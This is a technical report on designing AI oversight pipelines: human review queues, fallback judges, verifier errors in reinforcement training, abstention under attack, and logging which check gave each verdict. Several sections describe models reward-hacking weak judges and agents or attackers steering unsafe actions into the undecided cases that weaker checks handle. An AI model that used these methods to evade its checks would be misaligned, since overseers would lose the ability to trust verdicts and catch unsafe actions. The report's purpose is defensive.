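The radiologists also corrected the system, finding 20 cancers in scans that it had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's. But the count of 20 leaves out cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed, which take two to three years of follow-up to find.

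The study was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists preferred the AI software for scans already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system. Because radiologists read every scan, the results do not show how accurate they would be if they saw only the uncertain ones.

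### Including the reviewer in the test

Developers often test an agent alone and then promise that a person will handle the difficult cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, instead calculate the reliability of the agent and the reviewer together:

**R = c × a + (1 − c) × h**

Here c is the share of cases the system accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. They tried this with 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. For each agent, they used half the questions to choose a confidence level below which a person would take over, then tested that level on the other half. The table lists four of the systems that met a target of 76% with 95% confidence.

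| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without human help, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence predicted its errors less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a person.

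No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues say they assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no combination could exceed 90% in their tests. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the assumed accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna passes only if reviewers are at least 89% accurate, which is only one point below the assumed 90%.

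It is unclear whether reviewers can be right 90% of the time on the cases an agent is unsure about. Clinicians working alone in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were right on 62% of the decisions where the model was wrong or had deferred. Their task was different, but with reviewers at 62%, none of the 16 agents would have met the target at the confidence levels chosen for them. A designer can have reviewers judge a sample of the deferred cases and use their measured accuracy as h in the formula.

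### When cases arrive faster than reviewers clear them

Suppose the 2,000 undecided actions in the example arrive every working day and each takes two minutes to review. A reviewer who works eight hours without a pause clears 240, so keeping up takes at least nine people. Five people clear 1,200 a day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. After ten working days, 8,000 actions are waiting, and a new one waits nearly seven working days for its turn.

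Singh and colleagues give the general condition for a stable queue. If λ requests arrive per hour, the system defers a share s of them, and k reviewers each clear μ cases per hour, the queue stays stable only if

**λs < kμ**

Reviewers need to meet this condition with room to spare, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(μ − λs) hours. If the reviewer can clear 30 cases an hour, a verdict takes ten minutes on average when 24 cases arrive per hour, and an hour when 29 arrive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets each person's limit per batch, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still overwhelm people on a particular day.

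A pipeline with too few reviewers needs a second fallback, a rule for the actions they don't have time to review. The next table compares four such rules for one day with five reviewers. It assumes that reviewers never block a safe action and that they miss 10% of unsafe ones when they have two minutes per action. If they rush through all 2,000 actions, they have 72 seconds for each, and the table assumes, without data, that they then miss 30% of unsafe ones.

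| Rule for the other 800 actions | Accepted errors | Safe actions stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them waiting | 6 | 760 delayed, with more each day |
| Block them | 6 | 760 blocked |
| Let them through | 46 | 0 |
| Rush through all 2,000 | 30 | 0 |

Only the first two rules stay within the error budget of 9.92. Rushing may be the hardest to detect, because the log shows that a person approved every action.

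A pipeline can also take the review queue into account when deciding whether to defer a case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The model defers a question when the expected loss from its error exceeds the added burden of one more review, including the extra waiting it causes. As the queue grows, the model therefore defers only questions on which it is less reliable.

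As a simplified example, suppose each undecided action adds a loss of 0.05 for every minute it waits, and one reviewer takes two minutes per action. A new action with n actions ahead of it gets its verdict after 2(n + 1) minutes, so its waiting loss is 0.1(n + 1). At q = 5%, using a reviewer with a 10% miss rate gives a loss of 7 before any waiting, and blocking gives a loss of 9.5. Review is therefore better only if at most 23 actions are ahead in the queue. With a perfect reviewer, the limit rises to 73. Counting the delay to later arrivals would lower both limits.

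In Saketos and colleagues' model, the queue has a maximum length, and when it is full, the AI's answer stands. That may be reasonable for a question-answering service, but an oversight pipeline that worked this way would let actions through unreviewed when reviewers are busiest. Anyone who could flood the queue could then get an unsafe action through, unless the pipeline blocks whatever the queue can't hold.

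The model also assumes that experts are always right, and it learns how reliable the machine is only from cases that experts have finished. If the system overestimates the machine's accuracy on one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and never gets the expert answers that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming the worst accuracy that the data plausibly allow until more reviews come in. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which concerns posts awaiting human moderators, mentions another approach, in which reviewers spend part of their time labelling posts separately from the live queue.

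Cost formulas can hide the limit on how many cases people can review. In Singh and colleagues' main comparison, the rule with the lowest average cost sent 71.9% of cases to a person. Its reported cost was 0.021 per case, where a false alarm costs 1, so the comparison assigned each human review a cost of less than 0.03.

### Handover without warning

Reviewers need time to understand a case as well as to judge it. The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when people must take over without that time. In June 2009, the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings, a situation they had little training for. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never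 recovered it. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The accident had several causes, but the handover to the pilots has a close parallel in software. The autopilot stopped because it could no longer rely on its inputs, so the pilots took over with the same bad data. They also took over after hours in which the autopilot had done most of the flying.

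Claude Code's auto mode also hands decisions back to the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If Claude makes no progress and the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour. They are less worn down by prompts than the testers were after 50 of them, but probably know less about what the agent has been doing. The repeated blocks are signs of trouble, yet unless people catch far more here than they did in Anthropic's study, the switch replaces a strong reviewer with a weak one.

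Unlike an aircraft, a coding agent can usually stop and wait. The pipeline can freeze the task, show the user each blocked action and why it was blocked, and resume only when the user has dealt with them all. It can also keep the classifier running during manual approval, so that an action needs approval from both the classifier and the user. Where the work cannot pause, a Simplex-style backup controller has to keep the system safe while the person reviews the situation.

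### Making review stronger

Sending reviewers fewer cases is probably the most useful change, because the testers' catch rate fell so far during a session. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred about 1% of photographs, which they estimated would cut a month's human work from 302 hours to about three. A program can first fetch any records missing for an undecided action and rerun the strong check. The pipeline can then block actions that are very likely to be unsafe and send people only those in the score range where review is worthwhile. A firm may also want a person to see certain actions whatever their score. Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that does this for code pushes and pull requests.

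If a check has narrowed the question to whether a backup exists, the reviewer's screen should show only that question and link to the place where the reviewer can confirm the answer. The screen should mark anything unchecked as unchecked, since a blank may look like a pass. A model's guess, if shown at all, should appear only after the reviewer has given a verdict, as the alerts did in the German screening programme.

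The designer should set the time per case before deciding how many cases to send. If a careful review takes five minutes, five people working eight hours can handle at most 480 cases a day, and the pipeline has to block or restrict any beyond that. If the deadline passes without a verdict, the pipeline should treat the case as refused.

Finally, the designer can measure the reviewers' miss rate by planting unsafe test cases, as Anthropic's vendor did, and making sure that none can run if approved. As with an automated judge, the test cases should resemble actions that the strong check left undecided. If one case in every 50 were a test, the five reviewers in the two-minute example would see 24 a day between them, which would take about 2% of their time. They would also see unsafe actions regularly, even when real ones are rare.

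As before, 29 test cases without a miss are enough to meet the 9.92% limit. But a team that misses 5% of unsafe actions would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time, so a fair test needs many more cases, spread across the early and late parts of the shift. If the measured miss rate is too high for the budget, adding reviewers of the same kind will shorten the queue but not reduce the share of unsafe actions they approve. Until review improves, the pipeline should send reviewers fewer undecided actions and block the rest.

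## When the overseen system influences what goes undecided

Training and attackers can both change which cases the strong check leaves undecided. Developers often train a model against the same kinds of check that will later oversee it, and attackers choose what they send. So far, this report has treated the undecided cases as a fixed set. In the example, 2,000 of the 10,000 actions were undecided, and 100 of those 2,000 were unsafe.

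Suppose training teaches the agent to write its unsafe actions in a form that the strong check cannot decide. The 80 unsafe actions that the check used to reject now go to the fallback. Coverage falls only from 80% to 79.2%, which nobody is likely to notice. If the fallback blocks undecided actions, none of the 80 gets through. If the fallback is the judge that misses 10% of unsafe actions, the number of unsafe actions accepted rises from 10 to 18. If the agent also learns which unsafe actions the judge misses, that number could approach 180.

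### Three rewards for an undecided answer

During training, an answer usually earns 1 if the strong check accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. When the check cannot decide, the developer has three main options: give the answer 0, leave it out of training, or use a fallback judge's verdict.

As described earlier, many training algorithms reinforce the answers that score above their group's average. How strongly they do so depends on each answer's advantage:

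**advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation**

Training makes a model less likely to give an answer that has a negative advantage. In a hypothetical group of eight answers, the strong check accepts two, rejects two and leaves four undecided. The fallback judge would accept three of those four.

| Reward for an undecided answer | Advantage if accepted by the strong check | If rejected by it | If undecided, on average |
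|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| The fallback's verdict | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.26 |

If undecided answers get a reward of zero, they do as badly as wrong ones, so training moves the model towards answers that the check can decide. If they are left out of training, they do better than wrong ones, so an attempt that is going badly does better if the check can't decide it. If the fallback judge's verdict sets their reward, undecided answers do better on average than decided ones, because the judge accepts 75% of them and the strong check accepts 50% of the answers it decides. This holds whether or not the undecided answers are right.

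A simple model shows when the fallback's verdict pulls answers into the undecided region. Let the strong check be right whenever it decides, and let the model be right with probability a in either region. The judge accepts a share m of wrong answers and rejects a share w of right ones. A decided answer earns a on average and an undecided one earns (1 − w)a + m(1 − a), which is more when

**a < m / (m + w)**

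If the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, undecided answers earn more reward on every problem that the model gets right less than half the time. If the judge accepts only 1% of wrong answers, that threshold falls to about 9%. The incentive to give undecided answers is therefore strongest on the problems the model is worst at. A model can also find a kind of worthless answer that the judge often accepts, and this answer earns more whenever the judge accepts it more often than the model's honest work succeeds. This threshold is similar to the break-even point in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

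Penalizing rejected answers can create the same problem even if undecided answers earn zero, because an answer with little chance of acceptance then earns more on average if the check cannot decide it. An undecided answer should therefore never earn more than a rejected one. A developer who wants the model to admit doubt can reward an explicit "I don't know", since that does not release an answer.

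### Answers that hit a length limit

The best evidence on the first two options comes from training on maths, where a length limit cuts some answers off before they reach a result. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares giving these answers zero with leaving them out. It starts from the fact that, with zero,

**average reward = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers**

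so a model can earn more by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes.

In one run described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word pieces) cut off around 40% of answers at the start. When cut-off answers received a reward of zero, their share dropped sharply in the first 100 steps. The accuracy of finished answers also dropped at first, so the early gain in overall accuracy came entirely from finishing more answers. When the developers instead left these answers out of training, the share of cut-off answers rose steadily. Finished answers became more accurate while accuracy over all answers fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model earns reward without doing the task better. This can happen without any intention to avoid the check, because training makes wrong finished answers less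 likely and some of that probability goes to unfinished ones.

Leaving cut-off answers out of training brought no later benefit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, models trained with those answers scored as zero were as accurate as models trained without them. The developers scored cut-off answers as zero in their final training.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained coding agents and found that leaving out runs that hit a limit caused rewards to fall and training to eventually collapse. An earlier project, DeepSWE, had found that the same practice made training more stable. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to the starting model and the harder data. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that leaving out every cut-off answer pushed answer lengths towards the limit, while leaving out only selected ones made training more stable and gave better final results.

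Giving zero to a cut-off answer may punish sound reasoning. *DAPO* (2025) warns that this can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid, and proposes a penalty that depends on length. But it is often better to remove the reason the check cannot decide. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), many good answers were simply long. Leaving them out discarded most of the data, so too few answers remained in each group to compare, and the model stopped learning. Raising the limit fixed this. A developer can remove such causes first and then give zero to whatever remains undecided.

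### A model judge for answers that rules cannot match

The third option, using the fallback's verdict, is common in maths training. Programs use rules about notation to compare the model's final answer with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; since revised) tested three of these rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four training sets. When the rules accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they missed about 14% of the right answers. One verifier, for example, did not match 45° with π/4.

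The rules mark an answer wrong whenever they find no match, but a failed match is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The software is in effect recording undecided cases as rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

The problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, and the rules are more likely to misjudge the answers to those. It is much worse outside maths, with the three verifiers recognising only 35% to 58% of the right answers to general science questions.

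Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier, a downward cascade in which a small language model judges only the answers that the rules do not accept. Its overall accuracy looked high. On answers to problems from the DeepscaleR set, which they used for training, 98.6% of the hybrid's acceptances were right, compared with 99.5% for the rules alone. But about 30% of the answers that the model accepted were wrong. The overall figure did not show this because the rules had already accepted most of the right answers.

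Even so, the hybrid produced a better model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with the rules alone did not close the gap.

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On a fixed test set of answers that the rules had not accepted, 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%, and it recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%. But it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward jumped, while the model was getting worse according to GPT-4o, which they had score its answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The model had learned to get the judge to accept answers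 with no mathematical content.

The table gives the best score from each run. The science column is for one benchmark, after training on general science questions.

| Verifier used in training | Maths, DeepscaleR | Maths, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules, then a judge another team had trained | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

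The worthless answers in these runs never matched a reference, so every one of them earned its reward from the fallback. The rules did not fail, but the strong check's 99% precision gave no protection.

One discriminative judge held up better. A discriminative judge outputs a verdict directly, whereas a generative judge writes out its reasoning first. During training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the trained model's score on a competition benchmark rose until the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a misleading answer more text to influence. Their comparison does not isolate this cause, because the discriminative judge was also twice as large as the fine-tuned one and had been more accurate on the fixed test.

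A judge that no model exploited during training may still be unsafe. When Huang and colleagues tested the judges with several kinds of misleading answers, the original small judge accepted more than a fifth of the answers of some kinds, even though no model had exploited it in training. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find these errors, in which case a stronger model might exploit the same judge.

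Retraining a judge on known exploits protects it only partly. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, such retraining prevented all eight of the collapses seen before, but a new search still found text that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

### Why wrong acceptances do more damage

A wrong rejection in training usually does less harm than a wrong acceptance. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on decimal arithmetic by adding deliberate errors to a perfect checker. In their most extreme test of wrong rejections, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The model received almost no reward at first, but once it learned to answer in Chinese, it improved as usual. Giving undecided answers zero reward can work in the same way, because the model can switch to a form of answer that the check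 accepts. If no such form exists, because the checker rejects everything on a whole subject, the model learns nothing about that subject.

Wrong acceptances had worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, the model learned the style of answer that went with that word. Progress stalled early if that style suited sound arithmetic, and accuracy fell to almost zero if it went with poor working.

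A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. A checker that accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second made fewer errors at the start. The model seems to have learned from the one-sided errors to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that harm depended more on whether the model could find and reproduce an error than on how often the error first occurred. They add that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and that none had studied checker errors in training for long agent tasks.

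A developer can look for dangerous errors before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out the true reasons exactly. One flawed verifier checked only that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant facts as well. The model trained with this verifier scored 0.940 on it, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871.

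Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. In the original runs, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking, though the size of the damage varied when they repeated the experiment. This is a reason to fix a fallback judge's wrong acceptances first, even if more right answers then earn zero.

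### What the verifier's record cannot show

Huang and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to detect that the model was getting worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026), a paper on training with automatically checked rewards, proves that some outside information of this kind is necessary.

Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and right is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the average reward rises by half, but the share of answers that are both accepted and right falls from 48% to 36%.

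Training can make q grow by itself. In the simplest case, a model chooses among one right answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, with probabilities g, h and 1 − p. The logarithm of h/g then changes at the rate

**(1 − p)(h − g)**

so whichever of the two accepted answers is more common gains on the other. In a larger simulation, right answers became more common throughout when 10% of acceptances were wrong at the start. At 30% they first became more common and then less, and at 50% they declined from the beginning.

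The proof that the record cannot reveal accepted errors compares two possible worlds, one where every answer the verifier accepts is right and one where some are wrong. Suppose the same training runs in both worlds with the same random numbers. The model gives the same first answers, the verifier returns the same verdicts and the algorithm makes the same updates, so the next answers are also the same, and the two records end up identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of detecting real errors equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

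Moya and colleagues prove two further limits in a similar way. Even a monitor that knows some wrong answers were accepted cannot guarantee to identify them. And no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also making right answers less likely, because the record would look the same if the right and wrong answers were swapped.

Anyone who saw the verifier accept a blank answer would know that something was wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only guarantees that hold in every world consistent with the verdicts. A person who knows that a blank answer is never right can exclude some of those worlds, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

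In a hybrid verifier, worthless answers can earn a reward only through the judge, so a log showing that a growing share of rewards comes from the judge is a reason to investigate. The increase does not prove exploitation, because an improving model also writes more correct answers that the rules fail to recognise. Both explanations can produce the same counts in the log, so somebody has to check the answers to tell them apart.

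### How audits help

An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training as follows:

1. Choose some accepted answers at random and audit them.
2. For those that are wrong, calculate the change to the model that would make them less likely.
3. Remove any part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add the rest to the normal training update.

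Step 3 makes the correction selective. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the correction leaves the number of accepted answers unchanged, reducing accepted errors increases right answers by the same amount. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer.

If the audits cover every error the model makes and stay effective throughout training, the share of wrong acceptances after time t is at most

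**q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))**

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective the audits keep the correction, and D is the pressure towards errors from normal training. The effect of the starting share q(0) fades over time, and the limit approaches D/(4λκ). Doubling λ halves that limit if κ and D stay the same.

They also tried the method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a tempting wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After normal training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were right. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were right when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. This is strong evidence that partial audits can work, but the task was artificial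 and the audits were always right.

For a pipeline with a fallback, "accepted" covers whatever the pipeline lets through, so every acceptance needs some chance of an audit, including those from the fallback. The developer can audit risky kinds more often and weight the results accordingly. An error with a 25% chance of selection, for example, counts four times. Anything with no chance of selection is outside the guarantee. (The number of audits needed is a separate question.)

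Occasional access to a perfect checker gave weaker results in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using it on every tenth training step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but training that would have collapsed still did so, more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker and added correct working to it. If such a model were later overseen by the flawed checker alone, that checker would not stop it from dropping the correct working.

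### Abstaining when someone chooses the inputs

An attacker can influence what goes undecided without training. The calibrated thresholds described earlier rely on the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration cases. An attacker who finds one unsafe command that a check accepts can break that assumption by sending it 1,000 times.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show that a check can still give a guarantee if it may abstain and can examine inputs in batches. The learner has labelled examples of ordinary inputs and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. Their algorithm works like this:

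1. Find a rule that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on a large share of the new inputs.
3. Abstain on every input where the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains, and use the first rule on the inputs that are left.

Some other rule that fits all the examples would call the repeated command unsafe. The two rules then disagree on 1,000 inputs, and the algorithm abstains on all of them. A check that judged each command separately could not detect this pattern.

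The argument that the algorithm makes few errors assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates. If the first rule were wrong on a large share of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there and still fit every labelled example. Step 2 would then have found another rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also abstains on few ordinary inputs, because all the rules it uses agree on the labelled examples, which are ordinary too. This resembles the validators that Goel, Pei and Wang use to decide when a controller should stop.

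With n labelled examples and n new inputs, the theorem limits both the errors, as a share of the batch, and the abstentions on ordinary inputs to about

**√((2d / n) log₂ 2n)**

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. (It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.) For d = 10 and a million examples, the limit is about 2%. Bringing it down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 600 million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the square-root relationship in general. For a large neural network, d is so big that the guarantee would have no practical value, so the result is more useful for understanding what abstention can do than for certifying a model judge.

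The theorem does not limit abstentions on the attacker's inputs. No theorem of this kind could, because if every new input is unlike the examples, the only safe choice may be to abstain on all of them.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Most run-time checks must handle each input as it arrives, not in batches. Recent work studies a stream of T inputs in which an attacker can mix any number of chosen inputs with ordinary ones. The learner predicts or abstains on each input without knowing whether the attacker chose it, and then learns the right answer. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

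What can be achieved depends heavily on whether the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like, in the precise sense of knowing their probability distribution. For that case, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that

**mistakes ≤ d log(1 + β) / log(4/3), and expected ordinary abstentions ≤ 2T / β**

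where the designer chooses β. With d = 10 and a million inputs, setting β to a million allows at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, two ordinary abstentions. Setting it to 1,000 halves the mistakes to 240 but allows up to 2,000 ordinary abstentions.

Their learner tracks which rules still fit the answers seen so far. For each input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the answer were yes and if it were no. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more uncertainty. If that prediction is wrong, the true answer eliminates a substantial part of the uncertainty, and this can happen only a limited number of times, whatever the attacker sends.

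Without knowledge of the ordinary distribution, the problem is much harder. Edelman and Goel prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that even for some sets of rules with d = 1, the total number of mistakes and ordinary abstentions must grow at least in proportion to √T. In their construction, the stream has about √T blocks that look quite different from one another, and only one contains ordinary inputs. The learner cannot tell which one, so in every block it risks a mistake if it predicts and an ordinary abstention if it abstains.

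Blanchard and colleagues give the exact trade-off between mistakes and ordinary abstentions when an attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. A learner can limit mistakes to the order of T^α and ordinary abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and no learner can do better in general. Ignoring constants, with d = 1 and a million inputs, a learner can have about 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 ordinary abstentions. A designer who can collect inputs from a source no attacker can reach therefore has a large advantage.

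Much the same guarantee holds if the learner never finds out the right answer after abstaining, as usually happens when a pipeline blocks an action. But the learner still has to find out the right answer after every prediction. An oversight pipeline often doesn't, because an unsafe action it accepted may cause no visible trouble for months. The bound on mistakes then no longer applies, unless audits supply the missing answers.

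### When abstaining is not harmless

All these results also require that abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty, a condition Edelman and Goel state directly. Blanchard and colleagues give an example where this is true. A computer can guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early. If it abstains from guessing, it waits until the branch is known, so a hostile program that causes many abstentions merely runs at normal speed.

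Blocking an attacker's action is usually harmless in the same way, but passing it to a weaker judge is not. As before, the pipeline's accepted errors are the first check's mistakes plus the unsafe undecided inputs that the judge misses. The theorems limit the first number, but the second can grow without limit because an attacker can send as many undecided inputs as they like. Suppose the learner with at most 480 mistakes faces 10,000 unsafe inputs and abstains on all of them. If the pipeline blocks them, it accepts none. If it passes them to a judge that misses 10% of unsafe inputs, it accepts about 1,000, more than twice the limit on the learner's own mistakes. An attacker who discovers what the judge misses could get nearly all 10,000 accepted, even though the learner stays within its limit.

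Handing the undecided inputs to human reviewers has the same weakness, and a flood of hostile cases also takes their time away from other cases. Fetching more evidence and rerunning the strong check is safer, as long as the attacker cannot write the evidence.

Blocking can do harm too, if the attacker can tamper with someone else's input. Hidden text in a supplier's invoice might leave the check unable to decide on a legitimate payment, and blocking the payment would hurt the supplier. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues limits wrongful abstentions only on inputs that the attacker has not altered, so it does not protect the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using their method where unusual inputs come from people missing from the training data, because those people would bear most of the rejections.

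If some undecided cases must go to a judge that can accept them, the designer can limit how many it accepts. With a limit of ten a day, the judge can wrongly accept at most ten actions a day, however bad it is and whatever an attacker sends. The attacker could still use up the limit and leave ordinary users blocked. Separate limits for each user reduce that problem if the attacker cannot easily create new accounts. Keeping a limit on the total as well bounds the number of wrongly accepted actions even if the attacker can create them easily.

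## Recording which check gave each verdict

A daily limit on the judge's acceptances and an error budget both work only if the log shows which acceptances came from the judge. If the log marks every accepted action as "verified", nobody can count the judge's share, and the judge's weaker verdicts look as reliable as the strong check's. Verdict provenance is the record of which check gave a verdict, on what evidence, and for which version of the work.

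### Checks that never ran

The crudest mislabelling is to log a pass when a check produced no result. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a program that should stop a software release if any of its tests fails. One of the databases the gate needed had not been set up, so every test that read that database raised an error. Neither of the two tests for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The gate still reported PASS after 48 seconds, and the problem lasted about two weeks.

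The software had correctly recorded each missing test as "unavailable". But the gate counted violations only among tests that had produced a result, and passed if there were none. When no test produces a result, the count is zero, so the gate passes. A second rule passed the release unless a combined result was False, so "no answer" also passed.

Jeon's repair added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which stops the release. The gate also compares the number of tests run with the number expected. It derives the expected number from the test definitions, so adding a test raises it. The next release failed six of the eight tests, the same six that had been passing. A designer can look for this fault by giving a gate an input on which no check can produce a result.

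Some evaluation software already has such rules. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses a separate label, "no effective result", for checks that time out or give nothing usable. The test software in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) records a verifier's timeout as a failure. It also guards against a mistyped server name, which could have silently removed a verifier and turned a fail into a pass. (None of its 76 verifiers had this fault.)

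Retries can also hide a weak acceptance. Suppose a proof checker times out, and the software then asks one model judge after another until one accepts. This lets more unsafe actions through, just as letting an agent resubmit a rejected action does. But a log that keeps only the last verdict shows a single acceptance. The software should log every attempt, retry only when a check failed to run, and let any rejection stand. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of automated proof search, followed a similar rule. The proof checker still failed on three of 7,040 attempts after retries, and the study kept all three in the total as unsuccessful.

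### One flag for several sources

"Verified" can mean that a solver proved a claim, that a program found a matching record, or that a second language model agreed. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes six levels of verification, based on where the standard for the verdict comes from. Another model's answer gets the lowest level because, although it comes from outside the model under test, it may share that model's errors. The labels are easy to get wrong. In a survey of 17 papers, Yin at first placed one fact-checking system too high, then lowered it after finding that its verdicts came from a GPT-4-based scheme.

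When a fallback judge gives the verdict, the record should name the judge and its version as well as the level, so that a designer can look up the judge's measured miss rate. A judge that misses 1% of unsafe undecided cases and one that misses 40% would both be at the bottom level, although only the first may fit the error budget.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, has a fuller format. Each verdict is PASS, FAIL, ABSTAIN or DISPUTED, and comes with a confidence score, the evidence used and a tag for the kind of verifier, such as "policy checker" or "human arbiter". The protocol assumes that verifiers report their evidence correctly. It is safer for the surrounding program to fill in as many of these fields as it can, since a model judge may name a document it never opened.

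The record also has to identify the exact work that the check examined. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the verifier and the environment in which the verifier ran. Otherwise an agent could edit a script after the strong check accepted it, and the record would still show the edited script as accepted.

### "Satisfied" and "presumably satisfied"

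When a decision depends on several checks, the pipeline needs a rule for combining their labels. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use four verdicts, ordered from best to worst:

**satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated**

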